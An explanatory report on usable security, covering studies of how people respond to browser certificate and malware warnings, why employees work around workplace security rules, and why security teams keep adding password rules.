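Real attacks caused some later warnings. Felt and Ainslie's paper mentions that Facebook users in Syria saw certificate warnings when the country's telecoms ministry allegedly attacked them in 2011. Users in China saw them during attacks on connections to Google and to GitHub, a site for sharing program code. The average odds that a warning is real don't apply in such cases. If a government intercepts every connection to Facebook, almost every warning that Facebook users in the country see is real, and a dissident who clicks through may go to prison.

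These attacks disprove the claim that all warnings are false alarms, but not the claim that no warning had saved anybody. Disproving the second claim would take a case where someone saw a real warning, turned back and avoided harm as a result. The closest case is from 2011, when attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites. Browsers trusted DigiNotar, so the certificate would have passed their ordinary checks. But Chrome also had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites used, so it showed a warning. A Gmail user in Iran reported the warning, which helped expose the attack.

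Chrome doesn't let users click through certificate errors on sites with such "pinned" keys, so the user in Iran had no decision to make. The case is better evidence for blocking the connection when the browser can reliably detect a bad certificate than for asking users to judge uncertain cases.

### Warnings in the laboratory

Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, gave 100 participants tasks that led to certificate warnings on their bank's website and on a university library's. Akhawe and Felt's summary gives the click-through rates, meaning the share of warnings after which people went on to the site:

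| Browser | Bank | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |

Firefox 2 showed certificate warnings in a small dialogue box. Firefox 3 replaced it with a full page and made users take several steps to add an exception for the site. Some participants found this so complicated that they asked to switch to another browser, so part of the improvement came from people who wanted to continue but couldn't work out how.

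Many people also misunderstood the danger. In a survey by Sunshine and colleagues, fewer than half of respondents could explain a certificate warning accurately in their own words. One wrote, "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen". Using a Mac might be a reason to worry less about viruses, but it doesn't stop someone from intercepting the connection.

Laboratory studies probably exaggerate how often people ignore warnings. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 80% of Firefox users clicked through on their bank's site, but more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them. Some felt safe there, and some wanted to finish the task. People were also more careful when they had something to lose. In an earlier study with 57 participants, 53% clicked through a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those logging in to their own accounts did.

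### Twenty-five million real warnings

Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to warnings during their ordinary browsing instead of in a laboratory. They counted 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, most of them in May and June 2013. The count covered certificate warnings and warnings about sites on Google's list of pages that spread malicious software or steal passwords.

| Warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
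|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The warnings about malicious software and phishing were almost never false alarms, and most people obeyed them. This fits the explanation that people ignore certificate warnings because those are usually wrong, but it doesn't prove it, because certificate warnings also looked different and appeared on different sites.

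Users may ignore even an accurate warning if they already trust the site. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analysed 3.9 million of Chrome's malware warnings from early 2014 in *Your Reputation Precedes You*. Users clicked through 13.1% of warnings on sites that were new to them and 25.4% on sites they had visited before. In a separate survey, participants said that a well-known site was unlikely to be infected, so the warning was probably a mistake. But attackers can break into a reputable site or place an infected advertisement on it. When this happened to YouTube and other sites one day in February 2013, some news outlets told people to heed the warnings, and Chrome's click-through rate fell from 15% to 8% that day.

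Chrome users also showed signs of fatigue with certificate warnings. They clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common error, but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. They also dismissed the untrusted-issuer warnings faster. Akhawe and Felt suggest that expired certificates may also surprise users, because they usually appear on sites that worked the day before. Either way, the pattern is unfortunate because an attacker who makes his own certificate triggers the untrusted-issuer warning, which people ignore most.

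Few users looked for more information before deciding. They clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button in 1.6% of cases, and none of the Firefox users in the sample opened the technical details. Users of early test versions of the browsers, who are probably more technical than average, ignored certificate warnings more often than other users. They may be better at recognising false alarms, or just more confident. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because the browsers did not record which warnings were false alarms.

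### Why Firefox users turned back more often

Chrome's click-through rate for certificate errors was 37 percentage points higher than Firefox's, partly because Chrome repeated its warnings more often. Firefox could remember an exception and stop warning about that site, while Chrome warned on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a certificate error but visits a second such site nine times. She would click through one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox if it remembered the exception, and nine of ten (90%) in Chrome.

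Chrome also blocked access completely for 20% of its certificate errors, compared with 1% in Firefox, and the study excluded those cases. They included errors on important sites such as PayPal, where people might have turned back anyway. Akhawe and Felt estimate that these exclusions could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

To find out how much the design mattered, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, put a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome. They tested six designs against Chrome's usual one in August 2013, and recorded 130,754 warnings:

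| Design shown in Chrome | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Chrome's usual warning | 67.9% |
| The same with a picture of a policeman | 68.9% |
| The same with a picture of a criminal | 66.5% |
| The same with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| Firefox copy without its picture of a person | 55.9% |
| Firefox copy in Google's colours and style | 55.8% |

The researchers had added the faces because earlier studies found that people behave more responsibly when they feel watched, but the pictures made almost no difference. Copying Firefox's whole warning page into Chrome lowered the click-through rate by 12 percentage points. The real Firefox also showed a final dialogue box, where 15% of users turned back. Adding this box to Chrome might have brought the reduction to 20 points.

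An extra click by itself stopped few people. People who saw the Firefox copy had to click "I Understand the Risks" before the button to proceed appeared, and 98% of those who did then clicked that button too. Once users have decided to proceed, one more click does not seem to change their minds. The final dialogue box may have stopped more people because it was more complicated.

### Chrome's new warning

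Google then rewrote the warning and redesigned the page. It changed the heading from "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" to "Your connection is not private". The new text dropped all the technical terms and said that attackers might be trying to steal the user's passwords, messages or credit card details. Its reading level, by a standard readability formula, fell from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh.

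In the old layout, turning back and continuing looked equally important. The new one had a bright blue button for turning back, and users who wanted to continue first had to click a plain "Advanced" link to reveal that option. Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design" because users can recognize the browser's recommended choice from the page's appearance, even if they read nothing.

The new text and the new layout could each have changed what people did, so the researchers tested them separately on users of Chrome's test versions in the summer of 2014. They measured adherence, the share of warnings after which people turned back:

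| Text | Layout | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, with a grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, with a yellow background | 53.3% |

The better wording added 1.2 points, which could be chance. The new layout added another 26 points. When Google gave the grey version to everyone that August, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, measured over more than 20 million warnings both before and after the change. It was still 61% in December and early January, so the effect did not depend on novelty.

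The new layout both changed the colour of the button and hid the way through to the site, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. One extra click is unlikely to explain 26 points, given that 98% of people continued past the extra step in the Firefox copy. More likely, many users followed the blue button, or did not realise that "Advanced" led to the site. Users in the second group were stuck rather than persuaded by the warning. Felt and colleagues knew this might happen and watched Chrome's help pages for complaints from people who could not find the link. They found none, but could not count users who switched to another browser.

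### Safer choices without better understanding

Felt and colleagues would have preferred users to understand the warning and decide for themselves. They tested the wording of five warnings, including Chrome's old and new ones, in short online surveys with 7,537 responses.

Respondents chose whether someone who ignored the warning while checking her email risked getting malicious software on her computer or having a hacker read her email. The second answer is correct, and 49.2% of those who saw the new text chose it, compared with 37.7% of those who saw the old text. This is a real improvement, but it is no better than guessing at random between the two answers.

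Respondents also answered a question about what a hacker might be able to see. For a warning on Bank of America's site, the correct answer was bank statements, and 18% chose it whether they saw the old or the new text. Well over half chose "all of the above", which included documents on the user's own computer. Respondents were better at judging how likely an attack was. Whatever the wording, they thought an attack was more likely when someone was paying bills than when she was watching films, which suggests that they had some idea of when to take a warning seriously.

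The new text therefore improved understanding a little, but only the new layout made people turn back, and it did not improve their understanding. The researchers blamed conflicting guidelines on how to write warnings, which are supposed to be short and free of jargon but also specific about the danger. They could not explain an intercepted connection in two lines without technical terms.

A layout that persuades more people to heed warnings also turns them away from harmless sites just as often as from attacks. By the odds worked out above, users give up between 700 and 15,400 harmless visits for each attack they avoid. Google's researchers accepted this partly because they hoped that site owners who lost visitors to a warning would get a valid certificate, which would benefit everyone who visited later.

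### Removing the false alarms

Preventing false alarms saves users' attention and makes the remaining warnings more believable. Akhawe and colleagues therefore wanted browsers to take up less of users' attention, and urged website owners to use the free certificates that one authority had begun to offer.

The figures from 2013 give a rough idea of what this could achieve. Chrome's click-through rate averaged about 73% across the three main types of error. Without the untrusted-issuer warnings, it would have been 61%, even if nobody had behaved differently. That 12-point drop is as large as the one Chrome got from copying Firefox's page, and a little under half of what the new layout later achieved. Users would also have seen 56% fewer of these warnings. But only the layout's effect comes from an experiment, and nobody has measured how much more seriously people take warnings once they become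 rare.

Free certificates became much easier to get after Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in late 2015. Its software can also renew certificates automatically, so site owners don't have to remember when they expire. Browsers dealt with some causes of warnings on the user's side. Chrome now tells people with a wrong clock to correct it, and sends those on hotel Wi-Fi to the login page, instead of warning them about an attacker.

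As encryption became normal, browsers could also start to treat its absence as a fault. In October 2025, Google announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public website without encryption. This addresses a weakness Herley described in 2009, that a user who typed "paypal.com" could reach a fake site without seeing a warning. But most unencrypted sites are not under attack, so the new warning will also be a false alarm nearly every time. Whether people learn to dismiss it will depend largely on how many such sites they still visit.

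Browser makers and certificate authorities also agreed in 2025 to shorten the maximum life of a certificate, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. The maximum falls from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. A website owner who now renews once a year will then have to renew about eight times a year. If he renews by hand and forgets one time in a hundred, the chance that his visitors see an expired-certificate warning in a given year rises from 1% to about 7.5%. Automating renewal avoids most of this risk, but owners who don't automate it will cause more false alarms.

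## What do employees do when security rules get in the way of their work?

Employees usually can't openly refuse their employer's security rules, so those who find a rule unreasonable look for a way to get their work done without following it. These workarounds include borrowing a colleague's password and emailing a file that should have stayed on a protected server. Interviews with office workers suggest that workarounds are common, that most people who use them care about security, and that some managers accept them.

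### A limited supply of effort

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The decision depended on a rule's drawbacks and benefits for the employee, and on those she thought it had for the company. The researchers concluded that employees have a compliance budget, a limited amount of effort they will put into security rules before they start to evade them. They argued that managers can influence this limit and should save employees' effort for the rules that matter most.

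Typing and remembering passwords, delays, and restarting interrupted work all use up the budget. Sasse adds that the effort employees perceive matters more than measurable effort. *Human Factors*, a chapter of the computer security reference work CyBOK, points out that security also competes with other duties, such as safety rules and diversity training.

The same rule can take much more effort on some days than on others. Typing a familiar password takes seconds, but an employee who forgot hers while on holiday may wait 20 minutes for the help desk to reset it, and then has to invent and memorise a new one before she can look up a price for a customer.

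People's tolerance for a security measure also depends on how often it interrupts them. *Human factors* (Pelican Crossing, 2009), a column by Wendy Grossman, gives the example of logging in to six machines every morning and again after lunch, which is annoying but tolerable. It becomes intolerable if the machines log the user out after two minutes without typing. At 15 seconds per login, the twelve planned logins take three minutes a day. Being logged out of all six machines 20 times a day would add 120 logins, or half an hour.

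As an example of the burden on users, Sasse gives half an hour a day spent logging in and two hours a month spent updating passwords. In a month of 20 working days, this averages 36 minutes a day, or 7.5% of an eight-hour day.

### How the budget runs out

Suppose an employee will spend 20 minutes a day on security, and faces these demands:

| Time | Demand | Minutes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
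| 9:00 | Log in to six systems | 3 | 3 |
| Rest of the morning | Unlock the screen 12 times | 3 | 6 |
| 12:00 | Copy files to an encrypted drive | 5 | 11 |
| 13:00 | Log in to six systems again | 3 | 14 |
| Rest of the afternoon | Unlock the screen 12 times | 3 | 17 |
| 16:30 | Get approval to send a customer a file | 10 | 27 |

By half past four she has three minutes left, and the approval takes ten. She emails the file without it.

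Now suppose the customer asks for the file just after nine. The employee gets the approval, which brings her total to 13 minutes, and unlocking her screen throughout the morning brings it to 16. Using the encrypted drive would take her past 20, so she copies the files to an unencrypted one. After the lunchtime logins she has one minute left, and early in the afternoon she looks for a way to stop the screen from locking. Sasse mentions that mouse-jiggling gadgets and toy dipping birds are used for this.

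An employee can break different security rules on two days even though the rules are the same. Once her patience runs out, she skips whatever precaution comes up, and that may be the most important one of the day.

The best way to stop her emailing files without approval may therefore be to change a different rule. With single sign-on, where one login opens all six systems, the two rounds of logins might take one minute instead of six. Halving the number of screen locks would save another three minutes. Her total would fall to 19 minutes, leaving her time to get the approval.

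### What the model has not shown

The fixed limit of 20 minutes was made up for the example. According to CyBOK, people gradually become more likely to bypass security as the day's demands add up. Interviews with 17 people can't establish how large anyone's budget is, or whether it is restored overnight.

A simpler explanation for workarounds may be that employees judge each rule separately and break the ones that take more effort than they seem to be worth, as home users do in Herley's account. Someone who refuses to spend ten minutes getting approval at half past four in the afternoon might also have refused at nine that morning. Under the compliance budget, effort spent on one rule would also make people less willing to follow the next.

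An experiment could test that claim by giving similar employees the same demand after different amounts of security work. Without such a test, or some independent measure of the budget, anyone can explain a broken rule afterwards by saying the budget had run out. Sasse's slides, from about 2012, describe laboratory studies of perceived effort as ongoing.

### Why employees break rules

*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) draws on 126 interviews with American and British employees of a large energy company. Most described breaking security rules in their daily work, for three kinds of reason.

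Some employees could have complied but found it took too much effort. Half of the employees shared passwords with colleagues who needed access to a system, because getting the permissions changed "would take ages". About 53% had used their own unencrypted USB drives for data they considered sensitive, because the company's encrypted drives were slower and more awkward to use.

Others saw no reason to comply because they misunderstood the risk. They rarely considered that a personal USB drive might bring malicious software into the company. Many also thought the Windows password protected the files on a stolen laptop, but the password only controlled who could log in.

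A third group couldn't have complied even with better training. Their network drives had run out of space, the encrypted USB drives were too small for their files, or they had more passwords than they could remember.

The researchers then surveyed 1,256 employees about imaginary conflicts between security and work. In one, a team with an approaching deadline needs some restricted files, but several members don't have access, and getting it takes about a week. The most common response, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to everyone on the team's mailing list. The people who chose it rated its severity four out of five, so they knew it was risky. In their comments, most respondents described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, and those of breaking the rule as only possible.

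All four answers in the survey involved breaking the rule, so the survey can't show how many people would break it. If respondents had picked at random, each answer would have received 25%. The result is better evidence that people knowingly choose a risky workaround when they are in a hurry.

Threats of punishment do little to change this if employees don't expect to be caught. Suppose dismissal would cost an employee 500 hours' pay, and the company catches one violation in 10,000. Her expected penalty is

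500 hours × 60 ÷ 10,000 = 3 minutes.

When employers rarely carry out their threats to punish violations, it is still worthwhile for an employee to break a rule that takes ten minutes to follow. Employers may be unable to carry out these threats more often. Kirlappos and colleagues mention a company that declares any breach of its main security rules grounds for instant dismissal. To enforce this policy, it would have had to dismiss half of its workforce every month.

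### Protections of their own

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews from the same company and found that many people who broke the rules still tried to protect its information. They call this shadow security. For example, an employee may copy files to an unencrypted drive but delete them as soon as they are transferred, or write down passwords but take care over where to keep the list.

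All 118 participants understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. These numbers may be too favourable, because participants volunteered in response to a company newsletter, and people who care about security may have been more likely to volunteer. Even so, indifference is unlikely to explain the rule-breaking.

The participants' complaints were mostly practical:

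| What participants reported | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Security blocked their main task | 53 |
| Following the rules slowed their work | 47 |
| They devised their own solutions because IT support was slow | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used | 37 |
| They kept local copies of files because the network connection was poor | 12 |

A new team member waited about four months for access to the team's systems, and got it when he was about to leave. In the meantime he used other people's logins. He could not have done his job without them, so the company had in effect made password sharing a requirement of the job.

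The counts are a poor measure of how common each workaround is. In the earlier analysis, half of the employees shared passwords because of slow permissions, but here 13 of 118, or 11%, described using colleagues' accounts for that reason. The interviewers did not encourage people to admit breaking rules, so the lower figure leaves out anyone who didn't mention it. The earlier percentages rest partly on a subset of the interviews. Both analyses describe the same company, so neither independently confirms the other.

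Line managers played a large part in these habits. In the study by Kirlappos and colleagues, 57 participants said they made sense of security messages by talking to their manager or coworkers. Yet the three managers in the study had received no security training, and one said he gave his staff rules based on his own view of what was appropriate. As a result, each team had its own security practices, many of which the security department did not know about.

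Employees who complained through official channels often felt it was pointless. Eight said the company had ignored their concerns, and 13 others saw no attempt to improve matters. A security manager who hears few complaints may conclude that the rules are working, when staff have stopped reporting problems and started solving them on their own.

### When a delay can harm a patient

An office worker who waits for access mostly loses time, but a delay in a hospital can harm a patient. Ross Koppel, Sean Smith, Jim Blythe and others have studied how hospital staff share logins under this pressure.

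Suppose a nurse logs in to the ward's computers 60 times in a shift and each login takes 20 seconds. She spends 20 minutes of the shift logging in, and ten nurses would together spend more than three hours. They can save nearly all of that time if one of them logs in and leaves the session open for everybody.

Sharing can harm patients too. The record may name the wrong nurse, so a colleague who wants to check a dose doesn't know whom to ask. Someone who sits down at an open session may also enter an order for the wrong patient, because another patient's record was already on the screen. The hospital therefore can't protect patients simply by relaxing security, and needs a faster way to identify its staff.

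For emergencies, CyBOK suggests "break the glass" access, which lets someone without permission open a record but flags the access for review. A doctor can then treat the patient immediately and explain afterwards. This works only while such access is rare. If a department uses it 200 times a day and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take ten hours a day.

### Software that nobody approved

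Shadow IT means software, devices or services that employees use for work without approval. Van der Kleij notes that staff may turn to unapproved applications when the mandatory secure ones hinder their work. At the energy company, employees used personal USB drives because the encrypted drives were too small. One employee said "the first trick that was taught to me" was to get documents past the company's filter by asking the sender to change the file extension.

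The employer can't update software it doesn't know about, or delete company files from an employee's personal account after she leaves. But the employer can also learn from shadow IT which approved tools are missing or too slow. If staff send large files through a public file-sharing site and the company blocks it, they will look for another site unless the company gives them a usable way to send the files.

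AI chatbots are an especially tempting form of shadow IT because an employee can use one in her browser without installing anything. Suppose a chatbot saves her half an hour a day, and her employer takes three weeks to approve one. She would lose seven and a half hours by waiting. If she doesn't wait and pastes a confidential contract into her personal chatbot account, her employer and its customer bear most of the risk, since neither controls what happens to the copy.

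Stajano (2026) writes in *Users are not ungrateful* that soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people paid to fill in online questionnaires began using chatbots to get through more of them, without asking the researchers, who wanted human answers. He gives no figures. Any survey of unapproved AI use will probably miss some of it, because employees have a reason to hide it from their employer.

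An employee who could save half an hour by using a chatbot still has that reason to use it after her company bans it. The ban is more likely to work if she can use an approved chatbot that is nearly as good, such as one whose provider has agreed to keep the company's data confidential.

### The security manager's case

Employees can only protect information against risks they know about. Anyone who finds a USB drive can often recover files deleted from it, even though deleting them seems safe. People also keep shared passwords after they no longer need them. One participant at the energy company said five or six people still had a password after leaving the business or moving elsewhere in it. When many people break the rules, an intruder using someone else's account no longer stands out.

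When staff keep sensitive files on unencrypted devices, a single loss can be very expensive. In May 2006 the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported the theft of a laptop with personal information about some 26 million veterans and serving members of the armed forces. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, an investigation found that the laptop was not encrypted, and in 2009 a judge approved a government plan to pay $20 million to people affected. The lack of encryption doesn't prove that an employee evaded a rule, since the employer may not have required encryption.

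At $14.50 an hour, the wage Herley uses, $20 million pays for 1.38 million hours of work, or almost 14 hours per employee at an organisation with 100,000 staff. If encryption takes each employee a minute a day, it takes just under four hours in a year of 230 working days. Preventing one $20 million loss would then cover the wages for about three and a half years of time spent on encryption. The rule could be worthwhile for the organisation even though nearly every employee who ignored it would come to no harm.

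A security rule is justified only if people follow it. If half of the staff use ordinary drives because the encrypted ones are too small, the company bears the cost of the rule and still faces much of the risk. Larger encrypted drives would then improve security more than a sterner warning would.

### What might reduce workarounds

Nineteen of the energy company's employees said they behaved securely because doing so took little effort or was part of something they had to do anyway. For example, a new wing of the building had no assigned desks, so people couldn't leave papers out overnight. Twenty mentioned encouragement from colleagues. One worked with someone who would turn the picture on unattended screens upside down, so the team got used to locking their screens. Such habits may also overcome the awkwardness that van der Kleij says people can feel when locking a screen in front of colleagues.

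These are employees' own explanations, and there was no comparison group to measure how much difference the conditions made. Most of the researchers' recommendations are also untested. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse want companies to make secure tools work before running campaigns that tell staff to use them. That would mean enough space on network drives, an encrypted USB drive for everyone, and permissions that don't take days to change. Many interviewees said outsourcing IT had made the permission delays worse, because nobody nearby could make a temporary exception any more.

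CyBOK recommends measuring how long a security task takes before introducing it, and discussing with line managers how much time staff can spare. It also recommends treating a broken rule the way safety-regulated industries treat a near miss, by looking for the cause before an accident happens. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020) suggests giving employees paid time for security training and recording the total time they spend on security. An employer that has to set aside those hours has a reason to ask whether the training is worth the time.

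Another proposal, in Liu, Wang and Camp's *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, concerns risk instead of effort. It would give each employee a risk budget, with incentives to keep her behaviour within the level of risk the organisation accepts. She could then take an occasional shortcut when her work demanded it, but the organisation would first have to decide how much of the budget each risky action uses.

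Trusting employees may also help. *What Usable Security Really Means* (Kirlappos and Sasse, 2014) argues that companies neglect the option of trusting employees to do what is right for security. CyBOK cites research in which showing distrust encouraged bad behaviour. However, trust doesn't help people who want to comply but can't, for example because they are locked out of a system.

New tools can fail even when they are better than the old ones. Stajano's team at Cambridge developed Pico, a replacement for passwords that stored a separate secret key for each account. People had told the team how much they hated passwords, but showed little enthusiasm for the prototypes. Each prototype worked with only a few of their accounts, so they still needed passwords for the rest. They also already had ways of coping with passwords, such as notebooks and saved logins.

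Stajano attributes the result to the compliance budget, since Pico added a login method without removing the old one. The prototypes were also clunky, which could explain much of the reluctance by itself. An employer who adds a secure file-transfer system to three older ones should expect staff to compare it with the workaround they already use.

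## Why do security teams keep adding rules?

Employers blame security managers for breaches but don't charge them for the working time their rules take up, so managers have reason to adopt rules that cost their employers far more than they save. These rules tend to stay because a year without breaches can't prove that a rule was unnecessary. A comparison of password rules at 75 websites fits this explanation, although official guidelines could also explain part of the pattern.

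### A rule that suits the manager but not the firm

Suppose a firm has 5,000 employees and its security manager is considering a rule that takes each of them two minutes a day. Over 220 working days, at $50 an hour, the rule costs

5,000 × 2 × 220 ÷ 60 × $50 = $1.83 million a year.

It lowers the yearly chance of a $20 million breach from 2% to 1.5%, which is worth

0.005 × $20 million = $100,000.

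The firm should reject the rule because it costs 18 times what it saves. Even a rule that removed the whole 2% risk would save only $400,000. This rule would be worth having only if it took no more than 6.5 seconds a day.

The calculation gives a different result for the manager. Suppose she earns $200,000 a year, or $100 an hour, and would lose her job and a year's pay if there were a breach. The other 4,999 employees' time doesn't come out of her budget, so she counts only her own two minutes a day, which come to $733 a year. The lower chance of a breach is worth 0.005 × $200,000 = $1,000 to her, so she gains by adopting the rule.

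The rule may also protect her job after a breach, because she can show that she took the usual precautions. If this halves her chance of losing the job after a breach, her expected loss falls from $4,000 (2% of $200,000) to $1,500 (half of 1.5% of $200,000), and the rule is worth $2,500 to her. A rule that did nothing to prevent breaches would still be worth $2,000 to her, as long as her employer believed in it. If she also risked a personal fine of $200,000 after a breach, each of these benefits would double, though the firm would be no safer.

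There is little direct evidence of how security managers weigh their employees' time. Hielscher, Menges and colleagues (2023) held workshops with 30 chief information security officers, the executives in charge of security at larger organisations. The paper's title, *Employees Who Don't Accept the Time Security Takes Are Not Aware Enough*, quotes one of the officers, who evidently saw objections to the time as a fault in the employee's attitude, though one remark can't show how common that view is. But Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, cite research in several organisations suggesting that security managers systematically underestimate the burden of strict password rules.

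### Strict rules where users have no choice

Florêncio and Herley's own study compared the password rules of 75 websites. They measured how strict each site was by the weakest password it would accept. If the password must have at least N characters, drawn from a set of C possible ones, its strength in bits is

N × log₂ C.

A six-digit PIN scores 6 × log₂ 10 = 19.9 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker may need. The strictness of the typical site varied enormously from one group to another:

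| Type of site | Median strength | Number of possible passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Medium traffic | 8.3 bits | About 300 |
| Top and high traffic | 19.9 bits | 1 million |
| Banks and brokerages | 31.0 bits | 2.2 billion |
| Large universities | 44.5 bits | 25 trillion |
| US government | 47.6 bits | 218 trillion |

The sites with the most to protect did not have the strictest password rules, as they would if sites set their rules according to the danger. Fidelity, a brokerage that managed $1.4 trillion, accepted a password of six digits. PayPal accepted one of eight digits, although phishers put up 32,205 fake PayPal sites in 2009, more than for any other company in the comparison. USAJobs, where people apply for US government jobs, required eight characters including capitals, lowercase letters, digits and symbols.

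Strictness did depend on whether a site had to attract users. The median was 19.9 bits for sites that accepted advertising and 41.4 for those that didn't, and 19.9 bits where people could go to a competitor and 41.5 where they couldn't. An online shop may lose a sale when a customer forgets her password, but a student can't take her university account elsewhere. Florêncio and Herley conclude that most organisations have specialists who ask for stricter rules, but only some have colleagues with a strong reason to resist them.

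Banks bear both kinds of cost, because they refund most stolen money and lose business when customers can't log in. Their rules were stricter than those of the big commercial sites and much looser than those of universities and government, as one would expect from organisations that weigh one cost against the other.

The study can't separate competition from other causes, because nearly all the sites that accepted advertising were also commercial and gave users a choice. Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that universities and government agencies may have been under more pressure to follow official password guidelines. USAJobs was among the strictest sites, even though they classified it as having to compete for users. Of the six banks and brokerages whose assets they list, the two largest, Bank of America and Chase, had the strictest rules. The value at stake may therefore matter within an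 industry, even if it doesn't explain the differences between industries.

Some sites may never have decided on a password rule. *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023) found that 12% of websites accepted single-character passwords, often because that was the default in their web software. It also found stricter rules at top-ranked sites than at lower-ranked ones. This is compatible with the earlier medians, in which medium-traffic sites were the most lenient, but it shows that competition for users doesn't always keep rules loose.

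### Why a quiet year proves nothing

The website RockYou stored its users' passwords in plain text, and an attacker stole all 32 million. RockYou had accepted any five characters. After the theft it required eight, with at least two of the four types of character. The company used the breach as an occasion to add a stricter rule, though such a rule would not have helped, since the attacker could read a complex password as easily as "abcdef".

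A guessed password can give a security team a reason to add a rule, but no event can give it a similar reason to remove one. Herley (2016) explains why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Let X be all the passwords that satisfy a rule, and Y all those that will keep an account safe. To call the rule sufficient is to claim that every password in X is also in Y. A single guessed password that satisfied the rule disproves that claim.

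Someone who calls a password rule necessary is claiming that every password that will keep an account safe follows the rule. To disprove this, a critic would need a password that breaks the rule but will keep the account safe. Nobody can observe that, because an attack may still come. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but someone who favors longer passwords could always reply that the account would eventually be compromised.

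The firm with 5,000 employees has the same difficulty. It has an 86% chance of going ten years without a breach if it adopts the rule, and an 82% chance if it doesn't, so ten years without a breach would teach the manager almost nothing about whether the rule works. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow about 10,800 firms with the rule, and as many without it, for a year.

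A defender of the rule can instead make the weaker claim that it improves security. Researchers could try to test this by comparing people who follow the rule with people who don't. But if they find no difference, the defender can offer three explanations, any of which may be right. The rule may be a second line of defence, which helps only when the first fails. Attackers may have left the weakness alone because they had easier ways in. Or the attack may be too rare for a difference to show up. If no result counts against the rule, the weaker claim is as untestable as the stronger one.

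Rules that nobody can refute also pile up until they are impossible to follow. Suppose a user has 100 accounts, each with its own random 40-bit password. The passwords contain 4,000 bits, and she needs another 525 to remember which one belongs to which account. Memorising all this would be like learning the first 1,362 places of π. Each rule may be sufficient to stop some attack, but nobody can follow all of them from memory, so they can't all be necessary.

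This kind of waste is most serious when it recurs. Engineers who wrongly believe that only one method of encryption will do mostly waste the effort of building it once, but if they wrongly believe a password rule is necessary, its users waste effort on it every day.

Herley recommends stating in advance when a measure should make a difference. For example, "Regular password changes improve security" could become "after a leak, attackers break into fewer accounts whose owners changed their passwords in the last three months". In the 2017 IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, he suggests that managers ask what evidence would convince them that a policy was wrong. He had found no organisation that supported the common password rules with a testable claim or evidence of better outcomes. Some called the rules "tips" or "best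 practices", which avoids making a claim.

His argument explains why a bad rule can survive for decades, but a manager can still drop a rule without proving it unnecessary. She only has to judge that its burden outweighs its benefit, and measurements such as the test of regular password changes at the University of North Carolina can help her do that.

### Many advisers and one user's attention

An adviser who counts the minutes a rule takes may still overlook how it affects other people's rules. In *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011), Böhme and Grossklags treat users' attention as a scarce resource shared by everyone who gives security advice. Every false alarm or needless prompt leaves less attention for other advisers' rules, an effect economists call an externality.

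Suppose an employee reads ten security messages a day, two from each of five senders. If one sender starts sending four, she gets twelve and still reads ten, chosen at random. On average, she then reads 3.3 of his messages and 1.7 from each of the other four senders, so the extra 1.3 she reads from him replace 1.3 she would have read from them.

The others can win back their share by doubling their messages too. She then gets 20 messages and reads two from each sender, as she did at the start, but half of the important ones now go unread. If one sender went back to two messages while the others kept sending four, she would read only 1.1 of his. Each sender therefore has a reason to send more, although all five would be better off if they all sent fewer.

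Böhme and Grossklags discuss one remedy, a Pigovian tax, which is a charge equal to the cost that a decision imposes on others. A firm could do something similar by charging the security department for employees' time. The manager in the example would then have to pay $1.83 million for a rule that saves $100,000. On the open internet, nobody can charge the banks, browser makers and websites that interrupt the same user. The right charge would also be hard to set, since nobody has measured how much one prompt reduces the attention a user gives to the next.

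### When an extra rule is reasonable

Some rules that look wasteful are worthwhile for the firm because someone outside it demands them. If an insurer would charge the firm $2 million more a year without the two-minute rule, the firm should adopt the rule even if it prevents few breaches. The same is true if a regulator would fine the firm, or a large customer would leave after a failed audit. In these cases, the security manager is passing on a burden that someone else created. Whether the rule is worthwhile for society depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the list of required controls, and that person doesn't pay for the employees' time either.

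Official recommendations seem to shape what companies require. In *Please do not use !?_ or your License Plate Number*, Gerlitz, Häring and Smith surveyed 83 German companies and examined 64 of their password policies. Many policies matched the recommendations of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the German government's security agency. Many companies still required passwords to contain several types of character and to be changed regularly.

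In principle, an insurer with tens of thousands of business customers could do better than a list. It could compare claims from firms that have a rule with claims from firms that don't, which no single manager can do.

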